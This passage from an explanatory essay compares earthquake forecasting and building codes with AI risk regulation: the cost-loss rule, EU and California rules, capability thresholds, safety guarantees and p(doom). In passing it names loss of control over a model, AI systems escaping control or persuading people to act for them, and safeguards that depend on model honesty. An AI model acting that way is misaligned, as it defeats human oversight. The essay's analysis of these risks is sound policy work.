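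The calculation also relies on hindsight. Gulia and colleagues used tremors from a circle around the place where the earthquake later started, and placed the forecast earthquakes directly under the city at the depth where the real one began. Nobody could have made those choices in March 2009. They also studied this swarm because a disaster followed it. An official deciding whether to evacuate would need to know how often b falls like this without a large earthquake following. If 0.45% was accurate, there would be about 220 such days for every earthquake.

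Gulia and colleagues acknowledge this and want others to test the method on many past swarms, including harmless ones, and then on new ones as they occur, before anyone uses it in a crisis. An error of 0.05 in b, the uncertainty they give, changes the estimated probability by a factor of almost two. Their work is a good reason to track b, but it doesn't show that officials should have evacuated L'Aquila.

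### Protection that needs no warning

Most of the benefit of seismology comes from building codes. Jordan and colleagues compare the earthquakes in Chile and Haiti in early 2010. Chile's released about 500 times as much energy but did far less damage for its size, largely because Chile enforces strict building standards.

A building code needs only a long-term hazard level, such as the shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. Strong walls also protect people from earthquakes that come without foreshocks. Permanent measures do well under the cost-loss rule because a single payment buys years of protection. In another of Douglas and Azarbakht's examples, someone spends $20 on tying up gas cylinders that might otherwise fall and start a fire. This prevents an average loss of $10,000 if strong shaking comes, so the threshold is again 0.2%. If shaking at the design level would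 topple the cylinders, the yearly chance of that is about 0.21%, and the expected saving covers the cost within a year. Over 50 years, the expected saving is 50 times the cost.

Douglas and Azarbakht therefore advise people to take any measure that is worthwhile at the long-term hazard level without waiting for a forecast. Short-term forecasts help only with measures that are too expensive to keep up all the time but cheap enough to justify at a probability of perhaps 1%. In their maps of Europe, measures costing less than 1% of the loss they prevent pass this test around much of the Mediterranean but mostly not in the north.

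However, permanent protection is not always worth the money. Douglas and Azarbakht cite a review of eight studies of earthquake protection in which the benefits ranged from 0.08 to 15.6 times the costs. The benefits of extensively strengthening existing buildings are often smaller than the costs, except for the weakest buildings and those with many occupants.

### Does standing protection against AI need a probability?

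The closest counterpart to a building code would be rules that apply to every powerful AI system, whether or not anyone has seen a warning sign. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of experts on which measures would work. Depending on the type of risk, 62 to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 70 to 91% said the same about reporting safety incidents and sharing security information. Ninety-eight percent thought the audits were technically feasible.

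The cost-loss rule shows how much the case for such measures depends on an estimate of the danger. AIRO's main disaster scenario has 800 million deaths, which at its conversion rate would be a loss of about $1,760 trillion. Suppose governments are considering two measures, with costs and effects invented here for illustration.

| Measure | Cost per year | Share of the danger it removes | Worthwhile if the yearly chance is above |
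|---|---|---|---|
| audits and incident reports | $1 billion | one tenth | 0.0006% |
| an international slowdown | $800 billion | one half | 0.09% |

The published forecasts up to 2030 implied rates of 0.07% a year for LEAP's experts and 0.11% for AIRO. The audits would be worthwhile even if both figures were a hundred times too high, so governments would need to believe only that the danger was not vanishingly small. The slowdown would be worthwhile on AIRO's figure but not on LEAP's, and neither figure is precise enough to settle the question.

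The least reliable number in the table is the share of the danger that each measure removes. Engineers can test a reinforced wall in a simulated earthquake, but auditors have no similar way to measure how many catastrophes they prevent. An audit that misses a dangerous ability might encourage a company to release the system. Governments also have to decide how strict to make the rules. Stricter rules cost more, so the case for them depends more on the probability of catastrophe.

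### What AI rules require now

Some laws cover AI models based on how much computing power developers used to train them. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) explains that the European Union treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as possible sources of systemic risk. California's threshold is ten times higher. These thresholds are easy to check and require no estimate of risk, but they don't show how dangerous a model is.

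The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, as its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but offers companies a way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must identify the serious risks, write scenarios for each, model and estimate the risks, and compare the results with criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk is too high, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

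The code also requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts made jointly with other companies. Companies therefore already have to forecast when their models will reach a risk tier, though this requirement doesn't cover deaths or damage.

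Companies choose the acceptable level of risk themselves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they have to set it in advance, which prevents them from raising it just before a launch. But they can still set a high level to begin with. A building code would be much weaker if each builder could choose how strong an earthquake to plan for.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to a catastrophe. A catastrophe includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also includes damage of at least $1 billion, and lists ways a model could contribute, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human intervention and loss of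 control over the model. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters. The law sets no numerical threshold for "foreseeable and material", so two companies could comply while accepting very different levels of danger.

Companies' own frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the EU code with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A typical threshold is the ability to give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon, and companies promise stronger safeguards if they find that a model has this ability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that a capability is a source of risk rather than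 the risk itself. The danger also depends on who wants to make such a weapon, what else they need and whether the safeguards work.

Capability thresholds have one advantage over estimates of risk. Testers can check whether a model passes a test, but nobody can directly check whether its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 100,000.

Supporters of numerical limits therefore rely on models of the steps leading to harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss common risk tiers. They favoured defining the tiers by expected harm where modellers can calculate it, and using systematic qualitative models elsewhere. Touzet and colleagues suggest that governments set the tolerable level of risk, developers calculate a system's risk, and independent experts audit the calculation before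 a regulator approves the system. Companies would no longer choose the limit, but they would still have an incentive to choose optimistic inputs, so the auditors would need access to the evidence behind each input.

### Firm guarantees in five industries

Touzet and colleagues also compared risk management in the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries. They found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic analysis of other risks. A deterministic guarantee is a requirement that applies whatever the probabilities. Aviation rules, for example, forbid airliner designs in which a single failure can destroy the aircraft, even if that failure is very rare. Engineers must also show that combinations of failures are improbable enough.

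The guarantee is valuable because it holds even when a probability estimate is badly wrong. If the four AI safeguards from the earlier example all depend on the model being honest, a calculation that treats them as independent can be wrong by a factor of hundreds. A rule that no single failure may disable all four would force designers to look for the shared cause.

Such guarantees are hard to give for AI because neural networks are opaque. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on provably safe AI systems. In the meantime, developers could guarantee some things about a system's surroundings, for example that it isn't connected to laboratory equipment. That would help less against a system that can persuade people to act for it.

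The comparison is only moderately strong evidence for risk modelling. Eight of the nine authors work at SaferAI, which builds such models, and they credit modelling with only part of the safety gains in these industries. Finance is also a doubtful example, because many banks' risk models failed badly in 2008. But that failure supports the argument for firm limits, since banks with more capital could have survived bad estimates.

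### A loss that can happen only once

The cost-loss rule compares averages, which makes sense for a decision that people face many times. If shopkeepers take down signs 1,000 times at a probability of 0.5%, they spend $20,000 and prevent an average of $50,000 in losses. Humanity can go extinct only once, and nobody would be left to benefit from the years when people took the risk and avoided catastrophe. Some people therefore object to basing decisions about extinction on averages.

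A simple game shows the force of this objection. In each round, a player has a 90% chance of tripling her money and a 10% chance of losing all of it for good. On average her money grows by a factor of 2.7 per round, so a player who cares only about the average should never stop. If she plays 50 rounds, her chance of having any money left is about 0.5%. The average after 50 rounds is enormous only because the few players who never lose triple their money every time.

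Defenders of expected value reply that the method doesn't require repetition. People weigh probabilities against consequences when they decide whether to have a one-time operation. The player's mistake is to value the last tripling as highly as the first, when keeping what she has should matter more. Similarly, L for extinction should include everything that people would otherwise have gone on to do. That makes L much larger and the threshold C/L much lower, so this reasoning supports more caution.

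If L is infinite, the threshold is zero, and any chance of extinction justifies any precaution at any price. The rule would then justify both stopping AI, because it might kill everyone, and speeding it up, because it might prevent a pandemic that would kill everyone. So the rule helps only if L is finite. Governments could also cap the total probability they are willing to accept. A cap of 1% per century, for example, would allow about 0.01% a year. AIRO's estimate up to 2030 is about ten times higher, although it is for a disaster that most people would survive.

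Irreversibility also affects when governments should act. They can end a delay to AI later, though they lose the good it would have done in the meantime, but they can't undo an extinction. This favours delaying AI if better evidence is likely to arrive soon. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence may come too late, but point out that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions, for example. The irreversibility of a loss is therefore a good reason to accept weaker evidence than usual, but governments still need some evidence that the danger is real.

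### What is a p(doom) for?

Harford doubts that exchanging p(doom) figures is a good way to start a conversation about any of these decisions. He points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing a choice, such as making small talk, attracting attention or building a reputation. Even an accurate forecast may leave out what matters. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not seriously considered whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

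A p(doom) doesn't show whether the danger comes from engineered viruses or from AI systems that escape control, and those call for different precautions. It also doesn't show how much any precaution would help. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 50% and still reasonably oppose an expensive law that would barely lower it.

A risk analyst quoted in a newsletter by the AI critic Gary Marcus partly answers Harford. He writes that people care about p(doom) because those who put it higher are willing to give up more to reduce it, so he advises setting the decision thresholds before estimating the probability. In the earlier example, someone who puts the danger at 0.05% a year and someone who puts it at 1% would both accept the audits. They would disagree about the slowdown, and would have reason to argue about the probability only when deciding on that.
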